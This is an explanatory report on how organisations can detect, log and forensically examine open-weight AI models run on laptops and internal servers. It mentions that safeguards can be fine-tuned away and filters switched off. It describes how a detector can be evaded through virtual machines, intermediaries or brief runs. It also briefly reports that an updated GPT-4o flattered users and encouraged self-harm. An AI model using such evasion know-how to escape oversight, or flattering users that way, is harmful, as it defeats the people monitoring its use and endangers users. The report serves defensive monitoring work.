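# Monitoring open-weight AI models that run on local machines

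## What a local copy hides, and from whom

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine how the model turns input text into output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, regardless of the licence terms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses this term instead of the looser "open source" because developers usually keep the training data and code private. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that the developer controls or has approved, and users reach them through a website, an app or an API (a programming interface that carries text to the server and back). This difference largely determines who can observe a model in use.

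### One prompt by two routes

When an employee pastes her company's source code into a hosted model and asks it to find security flaws, the text goes to the provider's servers, where software can inspect it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories) over the prompt and the answer, assigns a severity to anything harmful, and looks for recurring abuse. The model may refuse if its developer trained it to decline such requests, or a filter may block the answer. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may hold the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results.

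The provider can also close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals.

Of these powers, logging is probably the one outsiders underrate. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some misuse looks harmless in any single request and can be detected only when a classifier compares many requests. For that reason, the company began in June 2026 to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Many firms in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise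 in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, automated systems scan them, and warnings go to the customer's staff. OpenAI exempts approved customers from content logging. A provider therefore may not monitor all use of its hosted models, but it knows which customers it has exempted and can withdraw the exemption.

Employers can also monitor their staff's use of hosted AI models. OpenAI lets enterprise customers download logs of employees' activity, and a company can at least detect connections from its network to known AI services.

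Now the same employee puts the same question to a model on her laptop. She downloaded the weights weeks ago and opens them in a local runtime, software such as Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp that loads a model and runs it on the user's own hardware. She can use the model with the Wi-Fi off, as the engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla points out in a guest article for VentureBeat. No traffic leaves the machine, so the network logs and the cloud audit trail don't record the exchange.

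A provider can't check or block what people do with a local copy. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A local copy still refuses some requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can often remove this behaviour easily. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters alongside a model, but users can simply switch them off.

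The developer also cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. It restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because existing copies of the open-weight model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, keep working.

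The laptop still holds traces of the model, such as a file of several gigabytes and a running process, and some desktop security tools scan for them. A company can also run an open-weight model on an inference server, a shared machine that serves many employees and can log their requests. Those logs restore the employer's record of use, though the model's developer still sees nothing.

### What people do to the weights

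Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, such as a firm's past support tickets, so that its behaviour shifts towards them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little.

Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, is a large part of why laptops can run large models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. According to Kandakatla, a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory can often run the smaller version at a usable speed.

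Any of these steps, or editing the weights directly, produces a derived model. People mostly take them for ordinary reasons, but the original safeguards may not survive. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues write that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The name of the model someone originally downloaded is therefore weak evidence of how the copy on the disk behaves.

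### Capability and use in late 2026

How much this matters depends on what a downloaded model can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

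The research group Epoch AI put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months. For cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025, and an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data were public and 8 to 10 where they were private, which suggests that public tests make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Three to seven months is a fair reading of the 2026 figures, and the private test results are a reason to lean towards the longer end.

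These lags describe the largest models, which do not fit on a laptop. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters. Models that fit on smaller hardware perform worse. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index the report used, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If that has held, a well-equipped laptop or desktop can now run a model comparable to the best of late 2025.

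Local adoption is harder to measure because most available figures count open-weight models wherever they run. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. Among those using closed models, 63% ran them in production, compared with 51% among those using open models. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to many different models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But hosting companies' servers process these requests, and the companies can log them.

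The nearest thing to a count of local use comes from a seller, Morgan, who runs Ollama. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, Morgan (2026) writes that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on desktops and that about 10 million developers use it each month. The 85% figure counts a firm with three such desktops the same as a firm with three thousand. The share of all prompts that local machines answer would be more useful, but it is hard to see who could measure it.

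The people behind these numbers mostly have good reasons. Business Standard (2026) reported that, among developers in Mozilla's survey who chose open models, 30% did so mainly for lower cost and 28% mainly for privacy. Morgan describes a financial technology firm that spent 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a contract for a closed model, then cut its token costs by 30% after moving most engineering work to open ones. That anecdote is only about switching to open models, and running them on one's own machines is a separate decision. Privacy is a more direct reason to run a model locally, since no data go back to a model provider.

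Some people use local models because they have no reliable connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones, without a signal. Others want independence from a supplier. AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or retire a model its users already have. Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, does not ask for an outright ban on open weights, though its chief executive wants mandatory safety testing for all models, according to Defense One (2026). The privacy these users want comes from the same lack of oversight that worries safety teams.

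### Five questions and four observers

"Monitoring" a local model can mean at least five things: checking whether a model is on the machine, recording what people ask it and what it answers, checking whether anyone has altered it, identifying the model it came from, or checking whether the licence and the employer's own rules permit this use. Each requires different evidence. An administrator who finds Ollama on a laptop still doesn't know what the prompts were, and might not be able to tell from a complete transcript of them that the weights came from a model with a non-commercial licence.

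Four kinds of observer might want to know about a model running on an employee's laptop: the employer, the original model's developer, the repository that distributes the weights, and outsiders such as researchers and regulators. The employer can make the laptop a managed device by installing its own administration and security software, which collects endpoint telemetry (records of processes, files, network connections and configuration). The largest repository, Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million models by Gillin's count. Outsiders rely on what they can find in public or obtain by request. The table shows roughly what each observer can learn.

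| Observer | Present? | Prompts and answers? | Altered? | Origin? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Often, on managed devices | Only if the laptop keeps a record | Can compare the file with the published original | From file names and download records, if honest | Yes, once it knows the model and the use |
| Developer | No | No | Only if a copy or its outputs surface | Only if a copy or its outputs surface | Knows the licence but not the use |
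| Repository | Sees downloads but not use | No | Sees altered versions that people upload | Mostly from what uploaders declare | Knows the stated licence but not the use |
| Outsiders | Only if the machine is reachable from the internet | Rarely | For published copies | For published copies, by testing | Only when evidence surfaces |

The developer, who knows the model best, has almost the emptiest row. With a hosted model it would have had the fullest.

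That matters because much of AI safety practice depends on the developer seeing how a model is used. In an oversight-based safety argument, a model is considered safe to use because someone would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time. This holds only if observers can see enough of the model's use, recognise the harm in what they see, and still have the power to intervene. Tse and colleagues found that many protocols in the general risk framework that their own accompanies assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release.

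Three measures make such claims checkable. Recall is the share of true cases that a detector finds, the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, and the false discovery rate is the share of its alarms that are false. In a hypothetical company, 50 of 1,000 laptops have a local model. A detector that flags 40 of those 50 has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 19 of the other 950, its false positive rate is only 2%, but 19 of its 59 alarms are false, a false discovery rate of about 32%.

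Coverage is the share of all model use that passes through a point where someone can observe it. Suppose 60% of a company's model use goes through hosted services and logged servers, and the rest happens on unlogged laptops. If harmful use is split between the two in the same proportion, a monitor with 90% recall on the observed traffic will catch 54% of it, and one with perfect recall would catch 60%. Both figures will be lower if people with something to hide prefer the laptops.

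## Finding local models on company laptops

To raise coverage, an employer first has to find out which laptops have a model on them. Asking staff isn't enough, because many hide their AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

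A November 2026 study tests Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows laptops for unapproved AI. The scanner mainly looks for agents, which are programs that send text to a language model, turn its output into actions in a loop, and have tools, such as a command line, to carry them out. The model can be hosted or local. The study matters for local models because it separates the kinds of evidence a laptop holds and tests what each kind can show.

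### What a runtime leaves behind

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence into six layers. A local runtime such as Ollama or LM Studio usually leaves traces in all six.

| Layer | What the scanner reads | What a local runtime leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, folder, publisher's signature | A program with a recognisable name in its usual folder |
| Running processes | Commands, parent and child processes, loaded libraries | A server process, or a library that runs models |
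| Network | Open connections and listening ports | A port open on the laptop itself, with no outside traffic |
| Installation | Records of programs, extensions and packages | An entry among the installed programs |
| Configuration | Settings, model folders, certain system variables | Settings and downloaded weights |
| History | Windows' own records of recently run programs | A trace showing that the runtime ran |

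The company's network equipment may record the download of a model's weights, but after that the company has to search the laptop itself to find the model. Ollama normally listens on port 11434, a number that other programs on the same laptop use to find it and send it prompts.

On the test machine, the commercial coding agent Claude Code also left traces in all six layers, while a short home-made Python script that behaved the same way left only two traces, a shell (the process that runs typed commands) and a connection to a model provider. Agent Detector's catalogue has signatures for 39 tools, seven of which run or store local models.

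Some of this evidence remains after the program is removed. The first author's workstation still had an Ollama folder although Ollama was no longer installed. Agent Detector labelled the folder "residue", the lowest of four levels, below "installed", "recent" and "active". Even "active" means only that a process is running. With administrator rights, the scan listed background services of two desktop AI applications as active, but those services run even when nobody opens the applications. An employer can therefore learn that a runtime is present without learning how much anyone uses it.

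### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Popular runtimes are easy to find, but a script that an employee wrote herself has no installer, publisher or catalogue entry. Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, for instance when a document editor starts a shell. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but this behaviour is less distinctive than it seems, because `npm install`, a routine command for fetching software packages, does the same.

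Canale and Soulis turn the problem into a short argument. They describe what an observer can record about a running program *p* as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behaviour of a program *p*, such as which processes start which others and how many connections they open. ι(p) is its identity, which consists of the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if they behave the same way, β(a) = β(b), but have different identities, ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector *f* that uses only β must give both the same verdict, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

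The paper rightly calls this statement trivial. How much it matters depends on how often ordinary software is nearly a twin. On the workstation, a simple behavioural rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows File Explorer, so near-twins are not hard to find.

Canale and Soulis also acknowledge a limit to the argument. Hosted models send their answers in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command when an answer ends. A detector that measured such patterns might tell an agent from a script, because the two would no longer have the same β. The study didn't test such a detector, so it is evidence against rules that look only at processes and whether connections exist, and it leaves open whether richer behavioural detection could work.

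Processor, memory and GPU load are also behavioural signs of a local model. *From Discovery to Defense*, a guide by Soto for the security company Splunk, lists heavy processor use, 8 to 32 gigabytes of occupied memory, spikes in load while the model generates text, and a burst of disk reading as the weights load. But video editing, games and scientific computing can produce similar load, and Soto notes that some models are small enough to run without a GPU. The guide sets no thresholds and leaves load out of its sample searches. Load is probably more useful as supporting evidence. If a scan has already found a runtime and a model file, a burst of GPU work by that runtime suggests that someone is using it.

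Agent Detector first identifies a process by its connection to a known model service or to a local runtime's port, and only then checks whether the process also starts a shell.

### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. Most kept a connection open to a real model provider, using an invalid key so that no model answered, and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three other programs were AI components, meaning AI software that is not an agent by itself, and another nine were benign. Of the benign programs, three used the same scripts as the agents but connected to services such as a package index, five did ordinary developer tasks, and one was a harmless script that had fooled an earlier version of the detector.

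Each program had eight seconds to settle and then ran for 24 seconds under monitoring by the detectors. The full set ran five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights, all on one laptop. The tests compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and with two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted connection and a shell running under it. The broader rule flags any program with those two features. The table gives the outcome that occurred in most of the five ordinary-user runs.

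| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument, and also flagged `npm install`. The list of names matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

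Agent Detector's perfect row overstates its accuracy. It found two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five, and with administrator rights it found only 11 agents. The program had also been corrected after it failed on five of the test cases, so those five show little more than that the corrections work. Even if the nine benign programs were a random sample of office software, which they are not, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 34%. The test is useful for showing which kinds of evidence fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how many false alarms a company would get.

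Scanning uses too little processor time and memory to be an obstacle. A typical scan took 154 milliseconds and about 22 megabytes of memory, so hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

Agent Detector missed the agent in all three extra tests of known gaps. One agent finished before the scan began, one ran inside a virtual machine on the laptop, and one reached its model through an intermediary that the catalogue could not identify. Continuous logging could cover the first gap. For the other two, Canale and Soulis recommend controls on the network and on virtualisation software. They designed the tool for employees who are not hiding anything, and they state that a determined person with administrator rights can evade it.

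### No real local model in the test

Only two of the 15 AI programs involved local models. In one, a small server on Ollama's usual port imitated a language model, and an agent on the same laptop used it. In the other, a process loaded a file named like a library that runs models, with no network activity. Agent Detector found both in all five ordinary-user runs. The two behavioural rules found neither, because they rely on outside connections.

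Both programs were stand-ins that loaded no weights and generated no text with a model. The only trace of a local runtime elsewhere on the workstation was the leftover Ollama folder. The result shows that the detector recognises a known port and library name, but it doesn't measure recall for real runtimes on real laptops.

That recall could be higher or lower in practice. An ordinary installation of Ollama would leave far more evidence than the stand-ins did, including a program name, an installation record and a folder of weights, so the common case should be easier to detect than the test cases. The detector has less evidence when employees change settings, use new runtimes or write their own programs. The catalogue also needs constant updating, even for the tools it covers. During the study, Canale and Soulis found that two GitHub Copilot products had started sharing a configuration folder,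 so the detector reported leftovers of a tool that was not on the machine.

### What eight scans add to one

In normal use, Agent Detector scans two minutes after each login and then every hour, so it can miss a program that is active only in bursts. To measure this, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted a hosted model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They ran 40 scans at random moments and detected the agent in 15 of them, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%.

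Hourly scans would run about eight times in a working day. If each scan has a one-in-three chance of finding the agent and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. At the two ends of the confidence interval, that chance would be 88% and 99.8%.

The study's timing results undermine the assumption of independence. In the main test, the same intermittent agent was detected in three of the five ordinary-user runs and in none of the five administrator runs. The difference came from timing, not access rights. The scans began at nearly the same points in every run, and the agent's activity was just as regular. The third scan detected the agent whenever it started before about the 26-second mark, but missed it when it started up to a second later, because the agent closed its connection at about that moment.

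Repeated scans can therefore keep sampling the same moment in a program's routine. In an extreme case, every scan catches the same third of the agents and misses the rest. The average chance of detection per scan is still one in three, but eight scans find only 33% of the agents, the same as a single scan. The detection rate for real schedules will fall somewhere between 33% and 96%, and the study can't show where.

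Agent Detector also has trouble identifying the model provider behind a long connection. Many providers share their internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on the laptop's temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. Canale and Soulis kept 12 such connections open for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. After 295 seconds, the detector could not link any of them to a provider because the records had expired. If an agent opens one connection in the morning and keeps it all day, only a scan within about the first five minutes can identify the provider, and an hourly scan has at most about a one in twelve chance of falling in that period.

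Even the one-in-three figure applies only while the agent is working. If an employee uses the agent for one hour out of eight, only one hourly scan has any chance of detecting it.

A local model needs no name lookup, so expired records don't affect its detection. Its runtime can keep a port open all day, and its files stay on the disk overnight. Scans for these traces depend on each other in another way, because a runtime missing from the catalogue at nine o'clock is still missing at five. More scans help catch brief use but do little to find a runtime the detector can't recognise. One scan is nearly as good as eight for checking whether a known runtime is installed.

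Scanning at random times would break the link between the scan schedule and the program. Scanning every minute would also help, and would use roughly ten minutes of processor time a day, based on the study's figures.

### Splunk's searches and Microsoft's list

Companies already have other ways to find local models. Splunk sells software that gathers logs from many machines so that analysts can search them. Soto recommends watching for the process names of common runtimes, the ports they usually open, their folders, large model files, and DNS queries for sites that distribute models. A computer sends a DNS query to look up the internet address behind a site's name.

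Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* turns part of this advice into three rules: one looks for a runtime starting, one for a new model file, and one for a lookup of a model site. They need Windows' record of new processes or equivalent data from other security software, and the file and lookup rules use Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity in more detail. Splunk labels all three "Hunting", its term for searches that give an analyst leads to follow up rather than raise an alarm on their own.

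These logs are continuous, so they can record a runtime that an employee opens for two minutes between hourly scans. Their weakness is that searches of them can match unrelated files. One of Soto's sample searches looks for Jan, a local runtime, by matching any new file whose name or folder contains the letters "jan". If the laptop logged their creation, the search would also match a spreadsheet called "January budget" and many files belonging to an employee called Janet.

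The same search would also often miss a model file saved from a browser. It collects new files in GGUF, a common format for local weights, and lookups of Hugging Face, but its last step discards any result it cannot link to a named runtime. Soto offers the searches as samples to adapt, and the packaged set has separate rules for files and lookups. Soto gives no recall or false positive rate, so a company would have to measure both on its own machines.

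Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for managed devices, identifies only the agents on a list of supported products and records which user has which agent on which device. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, Defender counts one agent. It also records each agent's version and process, and when it first found the agent. Discovery requires a suitable Microsoft licence and Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. It doesn't raise alerts by itself, but security teams can write their own rules to do so.

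Microsoft (2026) introduced the discovery feature as a preview in June. The October entry in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists it for Windows and macOS and describes only discovery inside WSL, a Linux environment within Windows, as still in preview. This suggests that the rest is now a regular feature and that Microsoft is working on one of the gaps in Canale and Soulis's test, where the agent in the virtual machine was running in WSL.

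For finding local models, Defender's list of supported agents matters more than the feature's release status. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced support for discovering more than 20 kinds of agent. Most are coding tools and assistants that normally use hosted models. The published category for local runtimes and autonomous platforms has four entries, of which only Ollama Desktop is mainly for running models on a laptop. LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and llama.cpp were not on the June list. Microsoft has said coverage will grow, but an empty Defender inventory is weak evidence that a laptop has no local model.

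Defender has a second feature, runtime protection, which inspects what some agents do. According to Microsoft's *defender news* (2026), it became generally available on Windows in November, although the practitioner Appel still called it a preview in a guide from late that month. Where an agent allows it, Defender checks the user's prompt, each request to use a tool, and the tool's output. Microsoft designed the checks to find prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that the agent will follow them. Defender can then block the action or just record it.

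Prompt injection is an attack on the agent, and the employee is usually its victim. This feature is not designed to catch someone who asks a local model for help with something harmful. It also covers little local use. For products without built-in inspection points, such as Ollama Desktop, Appel describes a fallback that examines traffic between the product and well-known model services. The fallback probably applies when Ollama Desktop sends prompts to hosted models, but prompts answered by a model on the laptop never enter that traffic.

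### Telling employees, and whether to block

According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, "end users are not notified or affected" by Defender's discovery. Agent Detector, by contrast, shows the employee a window when it finds an unapproved tool with enough confidence. The window lists the tool, links to the company's AI policy, and warns that IT Security will log both the detection and the employee's response. The employee has to tick a box to close the window, and it returns at every scan for as long as the tool remains.

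Agent Detector never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people with unapproved AI mean well and may not know that a policy exists, so telling them is often the most effective control. They also expect a ban to push use onto personal devices, where the employer could no longer monitor even part of it. Companies already have other software that can stop a program from running.

These are plausible reasons, but the study didn't test the window on any employees. People may well start clicking an hourly reminder without reading it. The log entry also doesn't prove that the employee clicked, because any program running under their account could create the same entry. Informing people does little to stop employees who knowingly ignore the policy, so an employer with a serious reason to ban one tool may still want to block it. Microsoft's administration centre has a separate page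 for this, but in May 2026 the page could detect and block only OpenClaw, a personal agent.

Agent Detector doesn't read the contents of prompts or files, and it records that a password-like key for an AI service exists without storing the key. But it still monitors people at work, so the employer needs a legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Canale and Soulis suggest relying on the employer's legitimate interest in security. Having employees tick a box does not count as consent, because they can rarely refuse an employer freely. Canale and Soulis also advise companies to assume that they need a formal assessment of the privacy risks before scanning every laptop every hour.

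French law is stricter, requiring employers to tell staff about such a tool before it collects anything about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would be enough.

Tool names recorded every hour add up to a timeline of when a person works with AI, which is why Canale and Soulis treat how long the logs are stored and who can access them as part of the design. Scanning every minute would catch more brief use but also make the timeline sixty times as detailed.

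## Recovering and logging what a local model was asked

A scanner that finds Ollama on a laptop gives the employer the program's name and a time. To learn what the employee asked, the employer needs the text of the prompts. Investigators can look for that text afterwards on the laptop's disk or in its memory, or the organisation can serve the model from a shared machine and record each request as it arrives.

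### Ten prompts in six environments

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested how much text three local runtimes leave behind. The study covered Ollama 0.11.8, LM Studio 0.3.24 and llama.cpp build b6316, each on a clean virtual machine running Windows 11 and another running Ubuntu Linux. Murtuza copied each virtual disk bit by bit before and after installing the software to identify the files it added. Murtuza then gave each program the same ten prompts, which ranged from a question about baking a cake to a request for a Python script. Some contained unusual keywords that would be easy to search for. After shutting the machines down normally, Murtuza searched their disks. The results were the same on both operating systems.

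| Program | Prompts on disk | Responses on disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten, with times, model names and settings | All ten |
| Ollama | All ten when typed at its command line; the same file omits requests from other programs | None in that file |
| llama.cpp | Those included in the command that started the program; none typed during an interactive session | None in the command history |

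The differences follow from how the programs work. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, explain that a language model keeps no conversation between requests, so the program with the chat window has to store the earlier messages and resend them at each turn. LM Studio has such a window, so it saves whole conversations. Ollama is mainly a server for other programs, and its history file holds only what people type at its own command line. llama.cpp saved no chat history in the test, and the prompts that survived were in the command shell's own list of recent commands.

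The gap in Ollama's records is smaller when people use it through another application that saves their conversations. Jeong and colleagues examined Chatbox, a chat application that can connect to Ollama, and found its conversations in a single settings file, with the time and model for each answer. A custom script that calls Ollama keeps only what its author chose to save.

For each downloaded model, Ollama stores hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of the model's files. If the hashes match those of a published model, the investigator knows exactly which weights were on the machine. LM Studio keeps text extracted from documents that users attach to a chat, and this text may remain after the original documents are gone.

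Ten prompts are enough to show where a program writes its records. However, the study's software list pairs LM Studio 0.3.24 with installer files numbered 0.2.22, which leaves anyone repeating the study in some doubt about which version produced the best result. Murtuza also suggests that a suspect's choice of llama.cpp can indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods. It is reasonable to infer skill, but the choice is weak evidence of forensic awareness, since plenty of developers choose llama.cpp because it is fast and has few dependencies.

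### Deleted chats

Jeong and colleagues published their study four months before Murtuza's, although Murtuza presents the later study as the first of its kind. Jeong's team created 100 chats in each of five Windows applications, deleted 50 through the application's interface, and tried to recover the deleted chats from disk.

| Application | Deleted chats recovered (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Jan | 50 |
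| Chatbox | 29 |
| LM Studio | 0 |
| Msty | 0 |
| GPT4All | 0 |

Jan got a perfect score because its engine wrote an unusually detailed log, which contained the conversations and even the API keys that gave users' programs access to hosted AI services. Chatbox occasionally backed up its settings file, and one backup contained 29 of the deleted chats. Neither company seems to have intended to preserve deleted conversations.

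The zeros are minimum figures because Jeong and colleagues did not search Windows' own backup copies or the disk space that deleted files had occupied. Murtuza expects LM Studio's chat files to be easy to recover from that space. Download records survived better. After users deleted five models, the download history of all five could still be recovered in Ollama, LM Studio, Msty and Jan. An investigator may therefore be able to prove which model an employee had but not what she asked it.

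### Memory, while the program runs

When llama.cpp runs interactively, the prompts may exist only in the computer's working memory. Murtuza captured memory during the chats but, unlike two other studies, reports no recovery rate.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random identifier in each prompt and searched the memory of llama.cpp's server after it had answered. They found 13 or 14 copies of each prompt. The server makes these copies as it unpacks the request, adds the formatting the model expects and converts the text into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes. It releases the memory after using each copy but doesn't wipe it. After 12 users had taken turns on one server, text from 11 of them was still there. A patch that wiped some of the copies reduced the total from 110 to 78 but left the same 11 users exposed.

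After the server process ended, a search of the memory regions it had used found nothing. A memory capture is therefore much more useful during a live incident than after a laptop has restarted.

Conversations with local models can also be recovered from phones. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues tested ten Android apps that run models locally. They deleted conversations through the apps but left the apps running. In every configuration, they recovered all the tokens in the active context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once, and some older text that had dropped out of it.

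Xu and colleagues also load the recovered state into a new session, where an investigator can question the model about the deleted conversation. They consider its answers credible evidence. But the model can invent details when it answers, so investigators would do better to treat the answers as leads and check them against the recovered tokens, which record what the user and the model wrote.

### Records that change with each release

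Companies build chat histories for their users' convenience and logs for their own debugging, not for investigators, so any update can remove records that investigators use. For example, early versions of Ollama wrote prompts to the server log. According to Splunk, recent versions no longer do this, a deliberate change for privacy and security.

LM Studio has mostly moved the other way. In September 2025, 17 days after Murtuza installed the test software, LM Studio (2025) released a version that could stream a model's input and output live to the command line. According to LM Studio, version 0.4.0 let other programs continue an earlier conversation by citing its number instead of resending all the text, so LM Studio itself has to hold the conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested version 0.4.21, prompts were still readable in an ordinary text log days after the sessions. The setting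 that controlled this was on by default. With it off, they found no prompts in the files they examined.

Ibrahim and colleagues found none in the files of Ollama 0.20.5 either, although Murtuza had recovered all ten from an older version. The results are compatible if Ibrahim and colleagues sent their prompts through Ollama's API, which the history file never recorded. Otherwise, Ollama changed its behaviour between the two versions. An examiner would have to test the exact version on the seized laptop to know what it saves, and an employer can't base a monitoring policy on files that may disappear with the next update.

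Murtuza proposes that companies such as Ollama and LM Studio offer a structured log that organisations can switch on, covering model loading, API requests, prompts and responses. Organisations that run their own servers can already get most of this information.

### Logging at a shared server

Employees' programs usually reach an inference server through a gateway, which checks the caller's key, passes the request to the right model and returns the answer. Because every prompt and response passes through the gateway, the organisation can record what a hosted provider would.

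By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, logs running statistics but not individual requests, according to Red Hat's documentation. Older versions logged incoming requests by default but not the answers, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does vllm serve write inference results to the log?* Newer versions log the prompt only when request logging is switched on and the logging level is set to the most detailed. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a user who had selected that level still saw the answers without the prompts. These logs are for debugging, and a gateway is a better place for an audit record.

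LiteLLM, one such gateway, records the key and team behind each request but stores prompts and responses only if an administrator opts in (*Getting Started with UI Logs*). Cloudflare's hosted gateway stores both by default (*Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads*, 2026). Splunk's add-on for Ollama instead collects the logs that Ollama already writes, on laptops as well as servers, and makes them searchable in one place.

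| Software | Recorded by default | Text of prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Running statistics | Off; what appears depends on version and settings |
| LiteLLM | Key, team, model, tokens, cost, errors | Off until an administrator opts in |
| Cloudflare | Model, provider, tokens, cost, duration, status | On unless the request turns it off |
| Splunk's Ollama add-on | Source, destination, request type, web address, status, response time | Missing for recent versions of Ollama |

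A company that leaves text storage off can't log the text of earlier requests by turning it on after an incident. LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings* states that turning on this setting affects only new requests.

Even with text storage on, a log may not show who sent a request or exactly which model answered it. If a whole team shares one key, the log identifies the team, but the field that would name the individual is optional, as an example in LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* shows. Giving each employee a separate key mostly solves this. The model's name may not identify the exact model either, because an administrator can replace the weights without changing the name. Storing a hash of the weights with each request would show which derived model answered.

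Tool use is harder to log. LiteLLM's log page shows which tools a request included and which ones the model called. But the employee's program normally carries out the call, often on the laptop, and the gateway receives the result only if the program sends it back to the model. A complete gateway log can therefore show that a model called a tool to delete a folder without showing whether the folder was deleted.

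Some responses will be missing too. According to NVIDIA's *Logging Reference*, the company's framework for running inference servers exports the text of requests only if configured to do so. Even then, when a chat fails or the user cancels it, the log keeps the request but omits the response. The user may already have read part of that response.

### Running a classifier over the requests

Once it has the text, the organisation can run a classifier on it at two points. A check at the gateway can block a prompt before the model receives it, but adds some delay. LiteLLM can store the results of such checks alongside the request. A later check of stored logs can't block anything, but it can compare many requests, which is why Anthropic keeps logs for 30 days. A company that deletes its logs after seven days, the example in LiteLLM's documentation, has far fewer requests to compare. The organisation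 also has to choose its own classifier, set the thresholds and find people to read the alarms, work that a hosted provider does for all its customers at once.

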